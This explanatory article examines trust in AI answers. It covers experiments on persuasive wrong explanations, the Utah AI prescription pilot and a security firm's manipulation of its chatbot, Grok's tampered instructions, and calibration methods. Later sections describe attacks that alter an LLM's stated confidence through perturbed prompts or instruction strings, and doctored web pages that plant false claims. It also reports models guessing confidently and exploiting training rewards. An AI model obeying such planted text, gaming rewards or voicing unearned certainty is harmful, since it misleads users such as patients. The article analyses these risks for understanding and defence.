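An error can't reduce a user's trust if she never finds out about it. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot 200 questions and gets ten wrong answers, but notices only two of them. Her experience suggests an error rate of 1%, when the true rate is 5%. An attacker who chooses errors she is unlikely to recognise will make her estimate even less accurate.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied deliberate manipulation that people may not notice. They imagined an attacker who can't change a model's answer but can change its explanation to make a wrong answer more convincing. Each of their 205 participants saw 40 exam questions, each with an answer and a short explanation that a language model had written. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

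Participants said they had judged by the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When participants relied on what they already knew, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The comparison between 4.53 and 4.59 probably understates people's ability to spot mistakes. Participants gave their reason after seeing the answer, and someone who recognised a mistake would naturally say that they had used their own knowledge. The mistakes left among the cases judged by the explanation are therefore mostly ones that participants hadn't recognised. Across all cases, trust was 0.37 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones, which is a fairer measure but still a small difference on a seven-point scale.

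The results varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

In medicine and business, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that explanations in factual subjects can sound authoritative even when false, while people have a better chance of finding the flaw in subjects that depend on reasoning. Difficulty probably matters too. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, but on hard questions, it was 0.20 points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Examiners choose wrong options that sound plausible, and someone without medical training may find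 one more plausible than the right answer.

The differences between subject areas are less certain than the paper's statistics imply, because the analysis treated about 8,200 ratings as independent even though each person gave 40. The lower trust in wrong answers about law should also give lawyers little reassurance, because spotting a weak argument in an exam question is quite different from spotting a false citation, which may appear in an otherwise sound argument.

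The most convincing explanations sounded like an expert's, citing research or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery and sympathy were generally less effective. Participants aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than right ones, while the small group aged 65 or over trusted them 1.07 points less. People who strongly trusted AI at the start were fairly good at telling the two apart, rating their trust at 4.61 on average for wrong answers and 5.78 for right ones, but they still trusted wrong answers more than other participants did.

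An ordinary hallucination with an equally fluent explanation would presumably have the same effect, since participants would see the same text. An attacker, however, can choose the subject and polish the explanation. Fan and colleagues did some of this polishing before the experiment began by removing the explanations that seemed least trustworthy.

Whether the previous answer had been right or wrong changed people's trust in the next one by only about 0.01 points. Over the 40 questions, average trust fell slowly from about 4.9 to 4.5. Fan and colleagues attribute the decline to repeated exposure to misleading explanations. But they had no comparison group that saw only right answers, and people may give lower ratings towards the end of a 45-minute survey.

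The researchers also report that trust fell much further when people detected several attacks in a row, from 4.1 after one detection to nearly 2.0 after ten. After ten answers in a row without an attack, it rose above 5.8. These figures are weaker evidence of loss and recovery than they appear, because the researchers inferred detection from the trust ratings themselves, counting any rating from 1 to 3 as a detected attack. Someone who has given ten low ratings in a row will probably give another, whatever the next answer is like. The researchers must also have used the ratings to identify runs of ten answers without an attack, because each participant saw only ten right answers, randomly mixed with 30 wrong ones.

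Participants' general trust in AI changed little. At least 62% gave the same rating before and after the experiment. Another 10.1% went from somewhat trusting AI to neutral, while 10.9% went from neutral to somewhat trusting it, even though three-quarters of the answers they had just seen were wrong.

If trust recovers as it did in the trivia study, the correct answers in a partial attack would also help the attacker. A user who noticed one planted claim but kept using the chatbot would gradually come to trust it again as she saw more correct answers, and could be just as easy to fool the next time.

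## What has happened to trust after real manipulations became public?

Changes in trust are harder to measure after a real manipulation than in an experiment, where researchers know who saw an error and can measure trust before and after it. A real manipulation usually becomes public through a news story that many users never read, and often nobody has measured their trust beforehand. Utah's record is unusually full because the state published letters, minutes and early data after letting an AI system renew prescriptions.

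### The Utah prescription pilot

Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs a public medical chatbot and a telehealth clinic. In January 2026, Utah announced that the company's AI could renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, under a programme that waives state rules so officials can test new technology. Fortune (2026) reported that renewals had begun the month before.

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how the AI prescription-renewal system works. A patient confirms her identity and answers questions about her health, and the system looks for her prescription in a national pharmacy database. It can then renew the prescription or refer her to a doctor. It handles only about 190 drugs and can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

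In March, Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported that the security firm Mindgard had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into giving dangerous advice about drugs and false information about vaccines. Mindgard said it had alerted Doctronic twice in January and that the support desk closed both tickets within days.

Mindgard had not tested the system that was renewing prescriptions in Utah. In *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told MedCity News that the Utah system gets the list of medicines from the patient's records and checks doses against outside databases. A chatbot that agreed to raise a dose therefore could not change the prescription. The manipulation also lasted only one session and did not affect other users. Mindgard's founder replied that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

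An attack in the researchers' own session is weak evidence of risk to an honest patient, but a dishonest patient who manipulated a prescribing system might get a drug she shouldn't have. Excluding controlled substances removes much of the motive to try, and Pavelle doubted there was a large black market for statins.

### What the medical board objected to

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board sent the state a letter on April 20 asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) noted that the letter came a little over a month after Mindgard's report, and a reader could easily conclude that the report prompted it.

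In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It also argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for every refill, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or drug interactions may have appeared. The letter doesn't mention the manipulation, and the board could have made both complaints about a system that nobody could manipulate.

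The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for May support the same conclusion. The board ratified the letter unanimously, and most of the concerns in the minutes are about how the state had launched the pilot and whether it would consult the board in future. The chair, Alan Smith, came closest to the subject of manipulation when he warned that a patient might leave out medical history, intentionally or not. The minutes don't mention Mindgard's report, but they are brief, and members may have discussed it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that also called for suspension, didn't mention the report either. It objected that the pilot might be illegal, that patients might not know whom to hold responsible, and that there was little independent evidence of safety.

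The manipulation may have added to the board's distrust, but it was probably not the main cause. Much of that distrust was directed at the state rather than the software. Smith told the Associated Press that officials had essentially informed the board that the pilot was happening and that board members had no say.

The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. Its main reason, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), was that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That reason would stop applying as the pilot progressed. In a later phase, physicians would review renewals soon after the AI had issued them, and after that they would check only a random sample. In July, ABC News reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

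The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the programme, responded to the security report on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It acknowledged the vulnerabilities and judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office. It also had no robust evidence yet that the pilot was helping patients.

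### What five months of data showed

In May, the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of all cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

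Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended about six or seven renewals that a physician wasn't ready to approve, and referred about nine patients unnecessarily. The first kind of mistake is potentially more dangerous, though a physician's request for another test doesn't mean the renewal would have caused harm.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a more flattering figure: in 97% of cases, at least one of two physicians agreed with the AI. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so this review could raise the figure but not lower it. Fierce Healthcare also notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

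Utah has set a higher standard for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. The company must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's results would miss the first target even at 97%, if the state calculates agreement the same way for both companies.

None of these figures measures resistance to manipulation. The physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient lied or forgot to mention a drug, the AI and the physician could agree and both be wrong. Physicians are also prone to automation bias. A rare attack would barely change the agreement rate, just as it barely changes a benchmark score.

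### Added checks and new pilots

The state kept the pilot but changed it. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the board, lists the changes: independent validation of the data, stricter requirements for health records, clearer terms on liability and the removal of one drug. An independent evaluation had also begun. The board's minutes record a special meeting in June with the AI office and outside experts. The board and the AI office later set up a joint working group.

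The requirements for health records may do the most to protect against false information, because they let the system compare what a patient says with what her doctor wrote. This helps whether she is lying or has forgotten something. The slides don't mention any test of whether the Utah system can resist the kind of attack that worked on the public chatbot.

In October, Utah went further and allowed an AI to issue new prescriptions. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of a patient's face and can prescribe one of eight creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reviews those for the next 400 afterwards, and from then on checks at least 10% once a month, though other accounts give slightly different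 numbers. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that Nolla must report any harm to patients within 24 hours.

If each patient gets one prescription and the reviewers find no harmful ones among the first 100, the true rate of harmful prescriptions could still be as high as about 3%. If they find none among the first 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may be good enough for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness and dryness, but it would be alarming for warfarin.

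Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. This directly addresses the board's complaint about consultation. The state also approved two more pilots, in which August AI will renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports agreements with two large health systems for future pilots.

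This expansion doesn't show that Utah's officials trusted AI more after the manipulation than before. A state can keep using a system it doesn't trust very much by demanding monthly reports, removing a drug from the list or making a physician approve every prescription. It may also continue a pilot because it wants the data.

A patient has far fewer options. She can check with a pharmacist, save the chatbot for less important questions, or stop using it, but she can't make Doctronic show her its errors or hire a second physician to review her case. If she leaves, the company may never find out why. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", but gave no figures. Repeat use also doesn't count the patients who left, and many of those who return have several prescriptions to renew.

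### Grok's altered instructions

Many more people saw a manipulation of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this stopped within a few hours. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's hidden instructions that directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic.

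Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler, according to PolitiFact. If publicity about such failures reliably drove users away, Grok's user numbers should have fallen.

Use of Grok rose steeply in 2025. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) cites estimates that Grok's share of daily US users of chatbot apps went from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% a year later. MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns* reports that daily downloads of Grok's iPhone app rose from 52,000 to 197,000 in mid-July 2025, just after the chatbot's antisemitic posts.

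xAI had released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9, which is the obvious explanation for the jump in July. Growth might have been faster still without the scandals. Kantrowitz also connects Grok's rise to its sexual content, and people who want that from a chatbot don't need to trust its facts.

Survey results differ from the download figures. In *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), the polling company Morning Consult calculated net trust, the share of Americans who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. Between April 2025 and April 2026, xAI's net trust fell by 5.5 points, the most of ten leading AI brands. The other nine fell by about one point on average.

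That difference can't all be due to the altered instructions. The same twelve months included the antisemitic posts and a scandal over sexualised images. Perplexity, another AI company, lost almost as much trust as xAI. The survey also measured trust in xAI rather than Grok, and about three-quarters of Americans either didn't know the company or had no opinion of it.

Opinions of Musk also make it harder to tell how the scandals affected trust in Grok. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found that people's views of Grok depended less on the product than on how they already felt about its owner. In Britain, YouGov found that views of Musk barely changed after the row over sexualised images, but 73% of people already disliked him, so his reputation had little room to get worse. Another YouGov comparison put Grok's quality score at -19.6, against an average of -3.6 for AI companies, but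 didn't show Grok's score from before the scandals.

The May manipulation was also unusually easy to notice, since anyone who asks about baseball can see that an answer about South Africa is wrong. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) documents a subtler change. In October 2025, researchers repeatedly gave Grok a prompt that tested how far it would endorse ethnonationalist pseudo-science. The web version's scores ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75. The developer version's average stayed at about 25, and xAI had not documented any change. The researchers infer that someone changed the web version's configuration. Most users could not have known about the change, so their continued use is not evidence that they forgave it.

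### Why rising use doesn't prove trust

Surveys about AI in general show the same gap between use and opinion. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a March 2026 survey of 1,397 American adults with a poll from April 2025. The share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, but the share who thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time was largely unchanged at 21%.

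These figures imply that at least 30% of adults had used AI for research without trusting it most of the time. That minimum assumes that everyone in the trusting 21% had also used it for research. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 16%, so the minimum had nearly doubled.

Other surveys also found more people using AI, but their results on trust vary with the question and the dates. Morning Consult found that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. The share who did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Average net trust in AI brands, however, rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to about 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. The brand survey asked whether people trusted each brand "to do the right thing", which is closer to integrity than to accuracy, so someone might distrust a company and still expect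 its chatbot to be accurate.

People may use a system they don't trust because it is free or quick, or because an employer expects it. They may also use it only for tasks where errors don't matter. In the Quinnipiac poll, 20% had used AI for medical advice, far fewer than had used it for research. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that the share of Americans who get news from chatbots rose from 6% in 2024 to 11%, while concern about AI spreading misinformation remained high.

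Total user counts can also hide the people who leave. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users when a manipulation becomes public. If 100 quit because of it and 300 join for a new feature, the total rises by 20% even though a tenth of the original users have left. Some of the newcomers may only be trying it out. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of conversations on X, found that most people who called on Grok did so only once.

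Low stated trust isn't necessarily a problem. Someone who trusts AI "only some of the time", as 49% did in the Quinnipiac poll, may be relying on it appropriately, or may be accepting everything while feeling uneasy about it. The poll had no question about whether people checked the answers they used.

The surveys also don't show that manipulations caused the recent fall in trust. Laughlin links it to a wave of bad news in late 2025 about layoffs, deepfakes, privacy and users' mental health. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT fell by 1.4 points in the United States but rose by 9.9 in India and 8.2 in Brazil. People in all three countries were using much the same product, so its errors alone can't easily explain why trust fell in one and rose in the others.

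To find out how a manipulation affects trust, researchers would need to follow the same users before and after it became public and record which of them had heard about it. They would also need to know how those users acted on high-stakes answers, such as whether they called a pharmacist before taking a tablet. Download figures and opinion polls don't contain that information.

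## Can stated confidence tell users which answers to trust?

The woman who takes warfarin can't audit a chatbot, but she could more easily decide which answers to check if each came with an estimate of how likely it was to be wrong. *Stated confidence* is the degree of certainty a model gives with an answer, either as a number, such as 90%, or in words, such as "probably".

If stated confidence were accurate, people could use it to tell whether an answer's chance of error was below the threshold at which checking becomes worthwhile. The film viewer's threshold was 60%, so she could accept any suggestion with a stated confidence of 40% or more. The lawyer's was 0.2%, so she could leave a citation unchecked only if its stated confidence was 99.8% or more.

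### Measuring calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, answers given with 45% confidence should be right 45 times out of 100 on average (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*).

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers at 90%, and 75 of them are right. The gap is 15 percentage points. Researchers usually summarise such gaps with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, measure the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) give the formula, which amounts to

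ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

If the chatbot also gives 100 answers with 60% confidence and 65 are right, the second gap is 5 points and the ECE is 10 points, or 0.10.

Wide bins can hide errors that matter. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 citations at 99.9% confidence, of which 97 are real, and 100 at 92%, of which 95 are real. If both groups fall in a bin from 90% to 100%, the average confidence is 95.95% and the accuracy is 96%, so the ECE is almost zero. But the lawyer would leave the first group unchecked, and its error rate of 3% is fifteen times her threshold of 0.2%. To confirm that answers given at 99.8% confidence are that accurate, she would need about 1,500 answers at that confidence level alone, all of them correct.

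The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. It doesn't need bins, and lower scores are better. For the 100 answers at 90%, each of the 75 right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of the 25 wrong ones contributes 0.9², or 0.81, so the average is 0.21. If the chatbot had stated 75% confidence in the same answers, the score would have been 0.1875.

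That chatbot would now be perfectly calibrated, but if it states 75% confidence in every answer, the lawyer can't tell from its confidence which 25 are wrong. Suppose a second chatbot also gets 75 out of 100 right, but states 98% confidence in 50 answers, of which 49 are right, and 52% confidence in the other 50, of which 26 are right. Its ECE is also zero. If she checks the 50 low-confidence answers, she will find 24 of the 25 errors, whereas checking 50 of the first chatbot's answers would find only 12 or 13 on average. The second chatbot's Brier score is also lower, at about 0.135.

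Researchers use a number called the AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The first chatbot scores 0.5, no better than tossing a coin, and the second scores about 0.81.

### Where the number comes from

The software already computes a probability for every token, so the way to estimate confidence that takes the least computation is to combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Companies often hide these probabilities from users. The probabilities also measure how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the claim is to be true. For example, "Don't take both" and "avoid combining them" are the same advice, but the probability is split between them, so each looks less certain than the advice itself.

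Another method is to ask the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. If eight of ten answers warn against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, the confidence in that warning is 80%. Asking ten times takes about ten times as much computation as asking once, and a model can repeat the same mistake, as models often did in Wind and colleagues' radiology test.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Users can do this with any chatbot, but the model generates its stated confidence like any other text, and nothing in the basic procedure makes that confidence match the model's accuracy.

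Tao and colleagues compared these methods on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for models. They converted hedging phrases into numbers with a small program trained on people's judgements. When GPT-5 was just asked the questions, its wording had an ECE of 0.47 and an AUROC of 0.50. Asking it for a numerical confidence score barely changed the ECE but raised the AUROC to 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4 did best when told to hedge if unsure, which cut its ECE from 0.54 to 0.20 and raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82. When it was asked for a number instead, its AUROC was 0.49, slightly worse than chance. A company therefore can't assume that a method that works for one model will work for another.

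Agreement among repeated answers gave the best results overall, though the researchers didn't report this measure for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 expressed its confidence more accurately when it wrote about 1,000 tokens of reasoning first.

Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably get more of these questions right. Higher accuracy alone would improve the calibration of a model that always sounds sure, because its confidence would be justified more often, but it wouldn't help a user find the answers that are still wrong.

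*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compared how firmly 16 models worded their claims with how often 20 further answers to the same question supported those claims. The two mostly didn't match. A general instruction to express uncertainty helped only a little, while more elaborate instructions that told models to reflect on their confidence improved the match by up to 61%. But this comparison only checks the wording against the model's own consistency, so a model that firmly stated the same wrong dose in all 21 answers would get a perfect score.

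### Why models guess

Some overconfidence comes from how developers train and grade models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so the student should always guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but on such an exam it still scores more on average than "I don't know".

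Most popular benchmarks use this kind of grading. If two models know the same amount, but one admits when it is unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses will rank higher. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, therefore want the main benchmarks to stop penalising "I don't know". They think adding a few separate tests for hallucination would make little difference, because developers would still want to do well on the main benchmarks.

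*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones. A model trained on their ratings can then get a higher reward for inventing a plausible answer than for admitting ignorance.

Better grading wouldn't remove the errors that arise earlier, when the model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that for facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, the hallucination rate after this stage should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to answer "I don't know" to such questions, but can't supply the missing dates.

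A model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. ChatGPT was close to the opposite extreme in a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review, which Ulmer and colleagues describe. When asked to identify news articles from short extracts, it was wrong 67% of the time, yet it hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

### Training models to admit doubt

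An exam can discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses nine. An answer with probability *a* of being right then earns *a* − 9 × (1 − *a*) points on average, which is positive only if *a* is above 90%. A model trained on this score should learn to answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. That threshold is higher than the film viewer needs and far too low for the lawyer.

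*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to avoid choosing one threshold for everyone. The model states its confidence with each answer, and the reward during training is an average over all possible thresholds. The user, or the software around the model, can then discard answers below whatever level suits the decision. If all thresholds count equally, the average reward works out as

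reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The model earns a point for being right and loses the Brier penalty.

Damani and colleagues at MIT used the same reward in a method called RLCR, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. A right answer stated with 100% confidence earns one point, and a wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns nothing. If a model's answers are right 75% of the time, it earns an average of 0.54 points when it states 90% confidence and 0.5625 when it states 75%.

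The Brier penalty is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the expected penalty is smallest when the stated confidence *q* equals the true probability *a* that the answer is right. The expected penalty is *a*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *a*)*q*². Its slope with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *a*), so it is smallest when *q* = *a*. The expected reward is then *a*², which is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right.

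Other proper scoring rules can fail this second test, including the logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. If a model has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50%, it earns 0.5 on average for correctness and loses 0.69, for a total of −0.19. It would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence, which earns zero. Training could therefore produce a perfectly calibrated model that gives useless answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares a wider range of rewards and shows that models exploit some of them in practice.

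Researchers are still developing these methods. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning. Tao and colleagues instead measured how much repeated answers from Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, agreed with each other, then trained it on sentences that expressed the matching level of confidence. On one set of questions, the ECE of its wording fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. The training questions came from SimpleQA. On the rest of SimpleQA, both measures improved much less, and the ECE was still 0.76.

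A developer can also correct the confidence an answer expresses after the model has written it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how sure an answer will sound to readers. If answers that sound 90% sure are right only 70% of the time, their software finds phrases that readers take to mean about 70%, and a language model rewrites the answer using them. Across five models, this improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of questions the researchers had used to fit the correction.

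All these methods learn from questions with known answers. Such questions are common in mathematics and trivia but much scarcer for cases like a patient who takes warfarin with an obscure herbal remedy. A model could therefore be well calibrated on exam questions and badly overconfident about that patient. A hospital would need to measure calibration on its own patients' questions, and measure it separately on the rare and dangerous ones.

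### What "very likely" means

Most people don't ask a chatbot for a percentage, so they have to judge its confidence from its wording. This is imprecise even between people. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which speakers and listeners used "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. The meaning also depends on the stakes. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it described deafness than insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A patient might therefore think a "possible" bleed more likely than a "possible" headache, even if the chatbot meant the same probability for both.

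In *"Very Likely" Means "Uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how people interpret phrases such as "very likely" with how well those phrases predicted GPT-4o's accuracy. They took the human figures from earlier psychological studies. To get GPT-4o's figures, they had it answer science questions using expressions of uncertainty, then found the value for each phrase that best explained which answers were right.

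| Phrase | People's average reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

A user who checked answers beginning "I think" and accepted those that GPT-4o called "very likely" would be checking the wrong ones. The exact fitted values are less reliable, though. An answer called "likely" surely isn't always wrong, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that values for rarely used phrases can be unstable. The values also come from one set of questions, so the same phrase might be a better guide on another subject.

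Numbers avoid some of this confusion, but Ulmer and colleagues warn that they can seem more precise than they are. People tend to treat multiples of five as approximate, and those less comfortable with numbers may misread them. A chatbot that rounds to the nearest 5% is no use to the lawyer, because it would report both 98% and 99.8% as 100%.

### What people do with it

There is some evidence that expressions of doubt help. Tao and colleagues cite two experiments, one from the 2024 paper *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, as showing that people adjust how much they rely on a model to how confident it appears. Reliable expressions of uncertainty could improve people's trust and the accuracy of their decisions.

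In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied what happens when models' expressions of confidence are unreliable. They asked three models to answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and to say how sure they were of their answers. When GPT-4o used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 15% of the time on average, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin.

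The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and tested them in that language and in English. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the beginning of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, where hedging is a normal part of speech.

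Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the user relies on it. For GPT-4o, that chance was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because they combine errors on exam questions with people's choices on geography questions, and assume that people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers.

It is also debatable whether the participants relied on the model too much. If 89% of strongly worded English answers are right and a mistake has no consequences, it would be sensible to rely on all of them. Doing so would be reckless when checking for drug interactions. The experiment measured how people respond to wording, but didn't test whether they become more careful when mistakes are more serious.

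Participants relied even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", than on strongly worded ones, so a chatbot sounds confident even when it never mentions its confidence.

Users may lose trust in a model that is confidently wrong, but only if someone discovers the error. Ulmer and colleagues cite research on human speakers in which confident people were persuasive at first but lost credibility when others found out they were wrong, while those who hedged kept more trust. A patient who gets a wrong answer from a model but comes to no harm may never discover the error.

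### Five altered answers in a thousand

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers with a stated confidence of 99%, and 990 of them are right. An attacker then makes five of the right answers wrong without changing the stated confidence. Accuracy falls to 98.5%, and the expected calibration error rises from zero to 0.005. The Brier score rises by about half, from 0.0099 to 0.0148, but is still excellent. An examiner couldn't be sure that anything had changed, because a perfectly calibrated model would make 15 or more errors in about 8% of such tests.

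The five people who get the altered answers see a stated confidence of 99%, but all of those answers are false. Calibration is averaged over all answers given at the same confidence, so it can be nearly perfect even when the highest-stakes answers are all false.

A good method of estimating confidence might assign lower confidence to the altered answers, depending on how the attack works. Asking the chatbot the same question ten times may expose the problem if its searches return different pages and the answers conflict. But if it reads the same doctored page each time, it will give the same false answer ten times. Poisoned training data could be harder to detect this way, because a model that has learned the false claim may repeat it consistently.

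Asking a model how confident it is also offers only a weak defence, because Chen and colleagues found that models can overrate their own corrupted answers. Training with a proper scoring rule wouldn't necessarily help, because it teaches a model how often it was right on the training questions. If the material for those questions included no planted false pages, the model couldn't learn from it how much such pages should lower its confidence.

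### Attacks on the confidence itself

An attacker might also change how confident an answer sounds without changing the answer itself. The seller of ibuprofen could make the chatbot state only 40% confidence in its warning about warfarin, rather than remove the warning. The patient would still read a true statement, but might ignore it.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether attackers could lower a model's stated confidence. Their software made small changes to a question, such as adding typos or swapping in synonyms, and kept those that reduced the model's stated confidence. They used medical exam questions, questions about common misconceptions, and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Most of their tests were on GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, which are now very old.

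One version of the attack, which replaced, swapped or removed words, lowered confidence by 7.6 points on average. It had no effect on most questions, but where it worked, the average drop was about 18 points. It also changed 42% of the answers that had originally been right. GPT-4o was less affected. Its confidence fell by 4.8 points on average, and 13% of its right answers changed. Some changes may have been reasonable, since removing a word can alter what a question means.

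A different attack added a string of words to the hidden instructions, where it could affect every question. In the worst case, it reduced Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 29.5 points. A dishonest operator could make such a change.

The models' confidence also changed too little when the questions changed. Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from questions one at a time, starting with the most important. Average confidence changed by less than 15% even when most of the question was missing, although the answers changed more and more often. Confidence that hardly depends on the question is unlikely to help users notice that something is wrong with the answer.

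They didn't test attacks that raise confidence, but suggest that these would have less effect because the models were already so confident. An attacker promoting a false claim may not need to raise the model's confidence. But they also found that phrases telling a model to change how confident it sounded caused very large shifts. If a model obeyed such a phrase in a doctored web page, the page could both give it a false claim and make it sound certain of that claim.

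Defences against the attack worked poorly. Obadinma and Zhu tried rewording the prompt and making random changes to it to disrupt the attacker's words. The attack remained largely effective, and both methods also altered the model's confidence on ordinary questions. Filters that look for suspicious text missed most of the attacks.

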